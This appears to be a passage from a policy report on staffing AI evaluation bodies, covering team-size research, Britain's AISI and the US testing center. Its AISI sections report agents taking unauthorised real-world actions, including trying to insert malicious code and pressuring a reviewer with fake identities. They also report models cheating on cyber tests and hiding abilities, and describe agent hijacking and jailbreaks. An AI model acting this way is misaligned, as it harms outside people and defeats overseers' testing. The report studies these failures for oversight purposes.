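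Huang and Xie deleted references at random from multi-author papers until their reference lists were about as long as those of solo papers. Disruption then rose with team size, whether they counted citations for two years or thirty. But the deletions may inflate large teams' scores. A solo author's ten references may be the works the paper depends on most, while ten drawn at random from a team's list of forty will include more incidental ones, which later authors have less reason to cite alongside the paper.

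They also devised a new index, which scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. The average score rises from 0.19 for solo papers to 0.25 for those with ten or more authors. They validated the index on six collections of celebrated work, including papers that won Nobel Prizes and Turing Awards. It ranked a celebrated paper above an ordinary one 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the collection, while the standard index did so 26% to 79% of the time.

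The new index may do so well partly because it rewards popularity. Suppose two papers cite the same reference, which has 500 citations, and one in ten of the later papers citing each also cites that reference. If the first paper has 1,000 citations, it scores (900 − 100)/1,400, or 0.57. If the second has 10, it scores (9 − 1)/509, or about 0.02. The two differ only in their number of citations. Prizewinning papers and papers by large teams both have many citations, so both would tend to score well whether or not they opened a new direction. Huang and Xie show that the length of the reference list can't account for their index's success, but that check doesn't address popularity.

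A reply, *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (2026), makes a cleaner comparison by looking separately at papers with 20, 30 and 40 references, which avoids deleting anything. Larger teams were still more likely to produce papers in the bottom 5% of the standard index, the ones that most strongly develop existing work.

There is therefore fairly good evidence that large teams more often develop existing work. The evidence that small teams more often open new directions is weaker, because the reply's comparison covers only the other end of the scale. Whichever side is right, disruption changes gradually with team size, and neither side reports a size below which teams stop being useful.

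### Laboratories and their leaders

A laboratory is more like an evaluation team than a list of authors is, because its members work together for years and share a budget. In *Research groups*, Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker studied 398 British biology groups, each run by one senior scientist. They wrote to 2,849 group leaders and used the replies from those who had been at the same institution for the previous five years. The average group had 7.3 members, including the leader, about three doctoral students and two postdoctoral researchers, and the largest had 31.

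The number of papers a group published over five years was roughly 10.1 + 1.9x, where x is the number of members besides the leader. Each additional member was associated with about two more papers, and this figure did not fall noticeably as groups grew. Papers per person did fall, because the leader accounts for far more papers than anyone else and makes up a smaller share of a larger group. A leader and five others would publish about 20 papers, or 3.3 per person, while a leader and fifteen others would publish about 39, or 2.4 per person.

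On these figures, twenty people in a single group would publish about 46 papers in five years, while four groups of five would publish about 71. That comparison leaves out the cost of three more leaders. Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker calculate that small groups are better value unless other members cost less than a fifth as much as a leader, which they think is unlikely in Britain. They also warn that appointing more leaders would probably lower their average quality. This matters in a new field such as AI evaluation, where few people have led such work.

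The formula probably gives leaders too much credit. The average paper had 9.3 authors, many of them from other groups, and a well-connected leader can be a co-author of work that someone else directed. But the pattern was similar when the analysis included only papers with the leader as first or last author, where the person in charge is usually listed in biology. Team size accounted for less than 20% of the variation in the number of papers and about 2% of the variation in the standing of the journals that published them.

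The number of technicians was not significantly associated with the number of papers. In biology, technicians may contribute to papers without being named as authors, or may maintain equipment that several groups share. This result is not a reason for an AI team to do without engineers, because the team would soon be unable to run its tests.

Other studies of laboratories have reached different conclusions about returns to size. *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research* reviews 51 studies, twelve of which reach an overall conclusion about research teams. Three found that output grows faster than team size, three that it grows more slowly and three that it grows in proportion. Two found that medium-sized teams do best, and one was unclear. For whole universities and institutes, nine of thirteen studies found an advantage in size. Large institutions may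 gain from sharing buildings, equipment and administration even when their teams gain nothing from growing.

Teams of the same size can also divide their work differently. Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, used 89,575 scientists' own accounts of their contributions to papers to distinguish leading roles, such as directing the research and presenting it, from supporting ones, such as collecting data. They measured how flat a team is by the share of its members in leading roles, so a team of ten with five leaders has a ratio of 0.5. After estimating this ratio for another 16.4 million papers, they found that hierarchical teams produced less novel work and more often developed existing ideas. People at the top of these teams published more, and the other members published less.

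Hierarchy may therefore explain part of the apparent effect of size, since large teams are harder to run without it. It may also be sensible for a team that has ten days to run a fixed list of tests, because such a team is not aiming for novelty and needs somebody to assign the work and settle disagreements. The findings on flat teams and on small groups with strong leaders are compatible, because Xu and colleagues count roles on a single paper while the biology study looks at who runs the laboratory.

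### From papers to safety work

Evidence on machine learning is thin, and none of these studies separates out AI safety papers. Wu and colleagues found that disruption declined with team size in 90% of disciplines, with engineering and computer science as the consistent exceptions. They note that their database covers only journals, while researchers in these fields publish mainly at conferences. In the 2017 version, fewer than 1% of the journal articles on artificial intelligence had more than six authors, so the data contain very few AI teams of the size funders are now considering. Park and colleagues cite studies in which AI research has become more disruptive over time, but a young field can open many new directions whatever the size of its teams.

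Even a perfect study of AI papers would leave two gaps. The first is that a paper's author list can be much smaller or larger than the organisation behind it. An institute with a hundred staff can publish a paper with three authors, who relied on colleagues to secure the computers, negotiate access to the model and maintain the test software. A consultant who works alone can appear on a paper with forty authors from a dozen institutions. The second gap is failed teams, since a team that never finishes a paper has no authors to count. Wu and colleagues also could not score the third of articles that nobody had cited.

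Citations also do not measure whether a safety test was correct, timely or complete. A faulty test with an alarming result may attract hundreds of citations, many from critics, while a sound test that finds no danger may attract few and a confidential report to a developer attracts none. Citations do not show whether a team covered biology as well as hacking, or whether its report arrived before the model's release. Lin and colleagues believe that small teams' best work takes ten years to be recognised. If so, a regulator deciding this month could not use that recognition to judge the work, even if it is excellent science.

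The distinction between opening and developing a direction is still useful for sorting AI safety tasks. Tasks that resemble opening a direction include demonstrating a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has seen in a model before, finding a new way to study a model's inner workings, and working out what evidence would show that a system is safe. One to five people with access to suitable models can do much of this work, and nobody is harmed if they drop a question that proves too hard.

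Most evaluation work resembles developing existing ideas. A team runs an established set of hacking tasks on each new model, extends a biology test to cover more of the steps in making a weapon, or repeats another group's experiment to check the result. Regulators do similar work when they apply the same requirements to different companies. These tasks benefit from shared software, routine procedures and a range of specialists, which favours larger teams, although the citation data do not show how large.

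A project can also start as one kind of task and turn into the other. Two people might invent and publish a test of whether a model deceives its users. Running that test on every frontier model before release would require engineers to adapt it, a second specialist to check the scores and someone to deal with the developers, but the original paper would still list two authors.

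## Britain's AI Security Institute, from a small taskforce to about 250 people

Britain's AISI offers more direct evidence than papers and patents, which cannot show how many people it takes to test each important AI model before its release. AISI grew from one researcher to about 250 staff in just over two years, passing through most of the sizes a funder might consider, and it was running tests for most of that time.

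### From one researcher to 250 staff

In April 2023 the British government committed £100 million to a taskforce on AI models. *Update on the UK AI Taskforce & upcoming AI Safety Summit* describes the taskforce as modelled on the country's 2020 Vaccine Taskforce, which had similar "agility and delegated authority". By June 2023 the science ministry still had only one AI researcher.

The Frontier AI Taskforce, as it became known, at first reported its growth in its researchers' combined years of experience. After 11 weeks they had over 50 years, according to Computer Weekly. At the end of October, Hogarth (2023), the technology investor who chaired the taskforce, reported that the research team had tripled and now had 150 years. These totals don't give a headcount.

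The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and took its present name in February 2025. The first usable staff numbers are from February 2024, when Hogarth's *AI Safety Institute* (2024) reported 23 technical researchers and a target of 50 to 60 by the end of the year. By May there were over 30. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gives about 250 staff for August 2025, about 90 of them technical. If the technical team grew steadily from May 2024 to August 2025, it had just under 60 members at the end of 2024, so AISI probably came close to its target.

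The other 160 or so worked mainly on policy, strategy and operations. In 2026 the AI Security Institute listed more than 100 technical staff on its website, so the technical team's growth seems to have slowed. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports roughly 100 employees that May, but this probably covers only the technical staff, since otherwise the institute would have lost more than half its people in nine months.

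AISI's funding is £66 million a year, or about £264,000 for each of its roughly 250 staff. Most of them earn far less than that, which leaves money for machines, contractors and large studies. AISI also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, and over £15 million to give to outside researchers.

On 24 October 2026 the government promised AISI a further £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists the work ministers expect, which is testing new systems, research and technical standards, but gives no number of posts. Spread over three years, the money would raise AISI's annual funding by about 60%. If most of it goes on computing, the headcount may barely change.

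### How it recruited

In a progress report quoted in Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*, the taskforce said its hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join the government. AI companies offered much higher pay, more prestige and more to learn.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) raised its pay by adding a large allowance to civil service salaries. In September 2026, its advert for the *Misuse Red Team* offered most recruits between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top level, a technical allowance of £70,395 nearly doubles the base salary of £74,605. The job is outside the government's usual pay framework for digital specialists. AISI still can't match what AI companies pay. The New York Times found that many AISI staff had turned down packages worth millions of dollars, and that some called their time there a "tour of duty", which suggests that they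 don't intend to stay permanently.

The advert also promises access to unreleased models, freedom to publish and a direct line to the Prime Minister's office, which money can't easily buy. AISI can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles, though it strongly prefers candidates who are eligible for a counter-terrorism security check. The European Union's AI Office in Brussels can hire only EU citizens.

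Hogarth told Transformer that the founders had set AISI up to act like "great startups within government", free of much of the usual bureaucracy. They also hired well-known people early. Geoffrey Irving had led a safety research team at Google DeepMind, Jade Leung had led the governance team at OpenAI, and Chris Summerfield was a professor at Oxford. Hiring them probably made it easier to recruit others. techUK's *Third Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (2024) treats keeping such people as crucial to AISI's reputation, and mentions one notable departure as well as the new arrivals.

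Hiring from the companies it tests could compromise AISI's judgement. Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his shares in the company after joining. But even without shares, a researcher who expects to return to an AI company in two years may hesitate to embarrass a future employer.

### What a larger team made possible

The table lists AISI's main results with the size of its technical team. Most of the dates come from AISI's publications list. The staff numbers are the nearest available, except for late 2024, where the number is an estimate that assumes steady growth.

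| Result | Date | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing begins | By February 2024 | 23 |
| Inspect released to the public | April 2024 | About 30 |
| First published test results | May 2024 | Over 30 |
| First detailed reports on named models | November and December 2024 | Perhaps 55 to 60 |
| First Frontier AI Trends Report | December 2025 | At least 90 |
| Results for Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | About 100 |
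| Results from the Zero Energy cyber range | December 2026 | Over 100 |

The AI Security Institute (AISI) began testing unreleased models with about 23 researchers. According to its *Fourth progress report* (2024), it also tested publicly available models in April 2024 on cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous action, and developers' built-in safeguards. Even basic "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, defeated the safeguards. If this early work was sound, a well-funded team of about thirty technical staff was large enough to do it. But outsiders could not check the earliest pre-deployment tests, because AISI published no detailed report on an unreleased model until November 2024.

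AISI's staff grew faster than the number of models it tested each year. *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, reported 16 models tested by November 2024. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) gave a total of more than 30 in December 2025. AISI therefore tested perhaps fifteen more models in those thirteen months, about as many as in its first year, although its technical team was far larger. The increase may have been greater, since "more than 30" is only a minimum.

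AISI seems to have used the extra people to study each model more thoroughly and cover more risks. In its first year it already used automated question sets, attacks by human experts, and trials that measured whether a model made novices better at harmful tasks. By the end of 2025 it had added a benchmark for early signs that a model could copy itself, and had tried ways to detect models that hide their abilities during a test. It now lists research on whether models behave as intended, how to control them if they don't, and how they influence people. Headcount is a good explanation for this breadth, because a hacking specialist cannot simply take over a study of political persuasion.

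Other results depended more on time than on team size. The Frontier AI Trends Report drew on two years of AISI's own tests, so a team of any size would have had to wait for the data. AISI also had a stock of finished tests by 2026. Before it tested Mythos Preview in April, it had published results from two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for an AI model to attack.

Access to Mythos Preview mattered at least as much as staff. Anthropic had withheld the model from the public because it might find and exploit security flaws, and The New York Times reports that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it. Without access, an equally skilled team of a hundred in another country could not have tested the model. AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

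The effect of money is harder to separate from that of headcount, because the two rose together after 2023. AISI probably needed money more than staff for its study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people, which had over 76,000 participants. A small team with enough money could pay for a study of that size. But money alone was not enough for a testing team in the taskforce's first months, when it had £100 million and one researcher.

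The work is also becoming harder. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, poorly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that by December two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest range, Zero Energy, which AISI had expected to hold out "for a lot longer". Evaluators can't tell which model is more dangerous from a range that every new model beats, so they have to keep building new ones. Even if thirty people were enough to evaluate the models of 2024, they may have been too few by 2026.

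### Two setup failures in 2026

On 28 July 2026 AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cyber test. They found that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person reviewing it. The reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

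The exercise consisted of 122 runs with seven models, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026). In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The activity started on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed it. Staff then stopped all the runs within about an hour.

AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters so that it could measure the models' full capabilities. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It had no system for monitoring the agents as they worked. In some runs, a faulty task description also led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules. A week earlier, AISI had published a finding that models cheated in all of its cyber capability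 evaluations, so it knew that they would look for unintended solutions.

Hiring more researchers would not have fixed this, because AISI already had finer network controls in all its other evaluations and could have used them here. Its size probably helped once the attack was under way, because it had security staff to spot the traffic and enough experts to review all the runs. A team of ten might not have known about the attack until one of the targets reported it.

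AISI now requires a reason for giving agents internet access in any test. It said it would build finer network controls into its cyber ranges, add monitoring that can block an agent while it is acting, and check that each task has a permitted solution. It also began auditing past evaluations and planned an outside review by METR, an independent evaluator. On 1 October it published an update on its changes to the testing environment and the work still to do. By then it had turned the episode into a new evaluation, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out similar unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

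The Zero Energy results two months later also had a setup problem. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security than the one Mythos Preview had beaten, and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

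A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. If all three had the same extra access, the error can't explain why the newer two succeeded where the older one failed. But it still weakens the evidence that the newer two could have broken in from the intended starting point. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could get them to do.

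AISI had over 100 technical staff, more than enough for a second person to check each setup before a test began. Whether anyone does this depends on how the team organises its work. A small team could also require a second check, but checking would take up a larger share of its testing time.

### Testing by consent

AISI cannot require a company to hand over a model or delay a release. The New York Times reports that it has no regulatory power and that its researchers are not told how companies train their leading models. AISI, however, says it has "privileged access" to companies' "development approaches". Both descriptions could be accurate if companies discuss their plans and methods with AISI but withhold the details of training.

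The government once intended to give AISI a basis in law. In November 2024 Ilott and Leung, then AISI's director and chief technology officer, welcomed the plan as a critical step towards "the power and independence required" for the institute's work. A year and a half later AISI still had no regulatory power. In October 2026 Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether it was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew.

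AISI's defenders have always argued that someone other than the companies must do the testing. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) wanted a neutral third party so that companies would not be "marking their own homework". Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister who founded the institute, used the same image in 2026 and said the job was one for democratic institutions. AISI adds that a state body can bring national security expertise to its assessments. These are good reasons to have a public tester, but they don't answer the objection that AISI needs the companies' permission.

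Beaumont, who was running AISI at the time, wrote that developers keep working with AISI because its evaluations are rigorous, reproducible and grounded in real risks. Joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards had revealed dozens of weaknesses. Xander Davies, who leads one of AISI's red teams, told The New York Times that companies try to fix what his team finds and then report back. Companies might be less open with a regulator that could fine them for those weaknesses.

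This is evidence that voluntary testing can make models safer, but it comes from companies that chose to take part. The count of models tested leaves out any that a developer declined to share, and a company has the most reason to decline when it expects a bad result.

AISI also needs fewer staff because it has no legal powers. If Parliament gave it duties to enforce, it would have to hire the legal staff a regulator needs, and its present headcount might no longer be enough.

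In late November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed that independent experts check how developers manage risk, possibly from inside the companies. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) records an exchange in which Byrne, a member of Parliament, asked whether the companies would accept this. Byrne said Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about its use of AI for safety. Burnham replied that the principles had come out of direct talks with the leading companies, including Anthropic. An agreement reached through talks would still depend on the companies' consent unless a law followed.

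### AISI against the five tests

AISI's size helps it most with coverage. In April 2024 about thirty technical staff worked on four risk areas, or seven or eight people per area. AISI now names seven research areas and also works on chemistry and biology. If it has 100 technical staff, that makes about twelve or thirteen people for each of the eight areas. The number of specialists per area is lower, because some of those people are engineers who serve every area, but it is still well above the three that kept the yearly risk of a gap to about 3% in the earlier calculation. AISI cannot use hiring to cover risks that depend on knowing how a company trained its model.

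AISI's work also does not depend on one person. The institute kept publishing through two changes of leadership, from Ilott to Beaumont as interim director, and then to de Zoete and Burnikell (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). A departure from a small specialist group could do more damage, because only a few people may carry out a particular test. The New York Times watched four experts break through the safeguards of one chatbot. In an institute of 250, though, others can take over the contracts, computers and software, and some of the remaining red-team members will know the methods.

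The reliability of AISI's findings is harder to judge. Anyone can download Inspect and dozens of the evaluations written for it, so other teams can repeat some of AISI's work. But they cannot check the many results that AISI keeps private because they contain sensitive material. At one point it had tested 22 models and published detailed evaluations of only two, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. It has published more since. AISI deserves credit for reporting both the cheating and its own setup errors, but both problems raise doubts about older scores, since a model that cheats can pass a test without the skill it measures.

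AISI has been fast when it had a model and a test ready. Its red team got past the safeguards on a new OpenAI chatbot in about six hours and could tell the company at once. The Mythos Preview findings took six days, but Anthropic had already decided to withhold the model from the public, so they were more useful to people defending computer networks than for that decision. AISI has been slower elsewhere, taking almost two months to reply to a parliamentary committee about a meeting. It already had about 250 staff a year before that, so the delay looks more like poor organisation than a shortage of people.

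AISI can deliver unwelcome news to the government. In a letter of 29 November 2026, its directors told the Prime Minister that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they stressed how uncertain this was. Burnham read the passage to a parliamentary committee the next day, and the government published the letter. But AISI is part of a ministry, and a prime minister who disliked the message could probably have kept it private. AISI is also not completely free to publish unwelcome findings about companies. It has reported weaknesses in models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but it relies on both companies to give it their next models. That dependence would remain even if AISI doubled its staff, but a legal right to test models and publish the results would remove much of it.

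## The American testing center and its $10 million budget

The US government's AI testing center is about as old as Britain's AISI but has roughly an eighth of the money. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. With perhaps a tenth of AISI's staff, the center has evaluated several leading models and written guidance for other testers. It lost two directors between April and July 2026, and members of Congress asked that year why it had stopped publishing.

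### Three names and no published headcount

The government announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The EA Crux Project, an online reference site, puts its first budget, in March 2024, at $10 million. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, describes the new mandate as more focused on national security and foreign AI. By late October 2026 the body had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI, so the new name does not mean the center has changed its subject.

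The center publishes no headcount. Its current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists its duties but not its staff. Its budget gives a rough idea of how many people it can employ. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. Adding 10% for other overheads, and then 10% for contractors and 8% for computing on top of that, brings the total to about $454,000 per person.

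| Name | In use from | Yearly funding | Staff this would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | $10 million | About 22 |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | June 2025 | About $15 million | About 33 |
| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | Autumn 2026 | $10 million | About 22 |

The $15 million includes $5 million from a federal technology fund, half of a $10 million loan that covered fiscal years 2025 and 2026. Fiscal year 2026 ended in September 2026, so the center's funding will have fallen by a third unless NIST found money elsewhere.

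These figures are estimates of what the center could afford, and the true numbers may be higher. IFP applies one salary to all staff, which overstates the cost of administrators, and the center also uses people whom other organisations pay. But even 44 people would be less than a fifth of AISI's total.

### Seventeen tasks

In July 2025 the White House released its AI Action Plan, which recommends more than 90 policies. Smith (2026), in *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*, reports that the center is responsible for seventeen of the plan's tasks. A March presentation by NIST (2026) shows that the institute's varied work under the plan includes testing models for national security risks, checking Chinese models for censorship, writing guidelines so that federal agencies can run their own tests, and helping to set security standards for AI data centers.

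A staff of 22 would have little more than one person per task. That ratio makes the workload look somewhat heavier than it is, because some tasks take only a few meetings a year. IFP also points out that the plan's recommendations are not binding, so the center can postpone some of the work.

The center might have enough staff if its only job were testing. Its web page lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the risks to focus on. Three specialists in each would take nine people, which a staff of 22 could provide if it did little else. But the center must also follow foreign AI, look for hidden backdoors in it, advise on standards and represent American interests abroad. A funder could make the present budget go further by removing some of these duties.

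IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending on AISI as a share of the government's total budget. That figure is a poor guide to what the center needs, because testing a model costs about the same in either country, whatever the government's total budget.

### What the center published

NIST lists a pre-deployment test that the center ran jointly with its British counterpart while both were still called safety institutes, so before February 2025. In January 2025 the center published experiments on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document so that an AI agent reading it will obey them. Its staff built an imitation of Google's office software, used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files, and publicly released the improved test code.

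Since then its best-known reports have been about Chinese models. The first, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In April 2026 the center tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and placed it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026).

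The center has also worked quickly. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The center finished its assessment 22 days later and published the main findings nine days after that, in NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It judged the model about as capable overall as one OpenAI had released six months earlier, and level in hacking with an Anthropic model only four months older. Outsiders can check much of this because anyone can download the model.

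Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to make it downloadable by 27 July. NIST's next report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), came out a week after the release, on 23 July. This gave people defending computer networks a few days' warning before the model was due to become downloadable. On average, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

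The assessment was narrow. Its estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability rests on one benchmark, a set of 41 tasks about flaws in the software that runs Google's Chrome browser. NIST says the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the two institutes could run. More staff would not have changed that. The center also had help with the tests. Carnegie Mellon University developed the benchmark, and the simulated network appears to be the British one that Mythos Preview had beaten in April.

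Standards work is a better fit for a small team, because a guide takes the same work to write whether ten testers use it or a thousand. The center has drafted advice on running benchmarks in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In November 2026 it followed this with a draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, on measuring how much a model helps someone do a task, which is open for public comment until February 2027. Consultation takes staff time, though, because staff have to read the submissions, and the center received about 400 on the security of AI agents.

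### Borrowed experts and a benchmark from Scale AI

Much of the center's expertise comes from other organisations. It chairs a taskforce on national security testing, which NIST (2024) presented as a way to bring together experts from across the government. By March 2026 its members included the departments of defence, energy and homeland security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. The center can therefore consult a weapons scientist without employing one, but the scientist may not be free when a developer sends a model for testing.

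The center also gets private benchmarks and data through agreements with outside groups, including METR, the research organisation RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio. Its agreements with frontier developers give it access to models before and after release, and permission to attack them in ways the companies' terms of service would normally forbid. Smith reports that the center also recruits guest researchers and works with nonprofits.

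The chemistry test DualChem shows how such a partnership divides the work. Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests for governments and businesses, published it on 28 October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a test of 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and making compounds. The questions are deliberately ambiguous, since a chemist could use the same process to make something useful or dangerous. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them.

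According to Scale's head of policy, the government chose chemistry as the subject and contributed its knowledge of the risks, while Scale had the capacity to build the test. Scale ran the test on about 30 frontier models. They typically answered half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. Models usually answered a question even when they recognised that it could have a harmful use.

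The center could hardly have produced this alone with 22 people and sixteen other tasks. Still, the partnership took 20 months to publish its first benchmark, from February 2025 to October 2026, and a larger staff might have shortened that. A model that gets 67% of the questions right has a good deal of chemistry knowledge, but the most important question is how much it helps human novices, and only a trial with them would show that.

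Another drawback of relying on Scale is that it sells its services to private companies, some of which may have an interest in how the models score. The center therefore needs at least one chemist of its own, and preferably two, to judge whether the questions are sound and the answer key is right. Scale's head of policy said the company could build similar tests in any field the government cares about. If the center accepted that offer in five more fields, it would need people who could check the work in each.

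### Two directors in one year

In April 2026 the center's new director, Collin Burns, held the job for four days. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) cites a report in The Hill that the White House pushed Burns out because of his ties to Anthropic, a company the administration had clashed with. A larger staff would not have prevented his removal, but the episode could make hiring harder because many people who know how to test frontier models have worked for one of the few companies that make them.

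His successor, Chris Fall, resigned on 20 July after about three months. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, notes that this left federal AI oversight without a permanent head. The Commerce Department gave no reason, but PYMNTS reports that the position was always meant to be temporary. If so, the failure was that no permanent successor was ready. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head of the center and was still doing both jobs in November.

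The center's technical work continued after Fall resigned. It published the GLM-5.2 assessment three days before he left and the Kimi K3 assessment three days after. A vacancy at the top probably harms negotiations with developers and other agencies more than it harms technical work. For example, when the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, it did not name the center among the agencies involved, although cybersecurity is one of the center's main subjects. With more senior staff, the center might have had someone to argue for including it.

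### Reports withheld and a line to the White House

In August 2026 Congress began asking why the center had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. In November an Associated Press story carried by ABC News still said the center had stopped publishing its research. But the halt was not complete, since NIST's list of the center's publications includes an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August, and the November draft on uplift.

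The 2026 model evaluations on NIST's list are all of Chinese models: DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The Action Plan asks for such reports, and they mostly contain findings that an American administration is glad to publish. They don't show whether the center can publish a bad result about an American model, which would be a harder test of its independence.

A decision by someone in the government, or terms in the developers' agreements, seems a likelier explanation for the missing reports than a shortage of staff. A small team under pressure might put off writing for the public so that it can test another model, but the center published two evaluations within a week in July and went on to produce long guidance documents. The agreements allow the center to share its results with developers confidentially, so it may have continued testing American models without telling anyone else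 what it found.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

Neither reading fits the timing perfectly. Congress was asking about the missing reports in August, but in November the former officials described the reporting arrangement as recent, so the arrangement may not have caused the halt. The timing is also a problem for the hope of money, because the administration had already asked Congress for a larger budget in the spring. Gold Eagle is better evidence for the optimists, since a center with supporters in the White House would be harder to leave out.

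AISI also has a direct line to the head of government, and it publishes findings about models from leading developers, so closeness alone doesn't prevent publication. The informality of the American center's arrangement is more worrying. If an official asks by telephone for a changed conclusion, there may be no record for Congress to examine, and scientists who object have no clear procedure to rely on, even if the center hires fifty more of them.

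The center's duties create a related conflict. NIST expects it to find faults in American AI, but also to support that AI's adoption and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. A report that an American model is dangerous could help a foreign regulator argue for such rules.

### Proposals for a larger budget

OpenAI asked policymakers to give the center more money and backing. The company risked little by asking, since the center tests its models but cannot block their release. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science director, told lawmakers that the center would benefit from more resources, and that Jay Obernolte, a member of the House of Representatives, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year. In October, Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington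 is weakening it* (2026) called for the government to rebuild its expertise.

The table sets the proposed sums beside what Congress has enacted, with the staff each would pay for at IFP's rates.

| Budget | Yearly amount | Staff this would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted for 2026 | Up to $10 million | About 22 |
| IFP's limited version | $26 million | About 57 |
| President's request for 2027 | $28 million | About 62 |
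| IFP's fully equipped version | $84 million | About 185 |
| Obernolte's estimate | Close to $100 million | Up to 220 |

IFP based its two versions on conversations with leading evaluation organisations and on staffing at bodies such as AISI. The limited version would run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, but omit many secondary tasks. The equipped version would do everything in the Action Plan. IFP calls $26 million the minimum for a meaningful contribution to the plan as a whole, but does not argue that the center fails below that amount. The center's output on $10 million to $15 million suggests that a smaller budget can pay for useful work on part of the plan.

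IFP's larger figure may be too low. IFP assumes that a set of tests can last many years before needing major changes, so that engineers can move on to other work, but AISI's cyber ranges did not last nearly that long.

The president's request would add $17 million to a base of $11 million, for a total of $28 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). IFP puts the total at $27 million and notes that officials prepared the request before the release of Mythos Preview. In June both chambers of Congress were still working on the 2027 budget, and in November ABC News still gave the center's allocation as $10 million a year.

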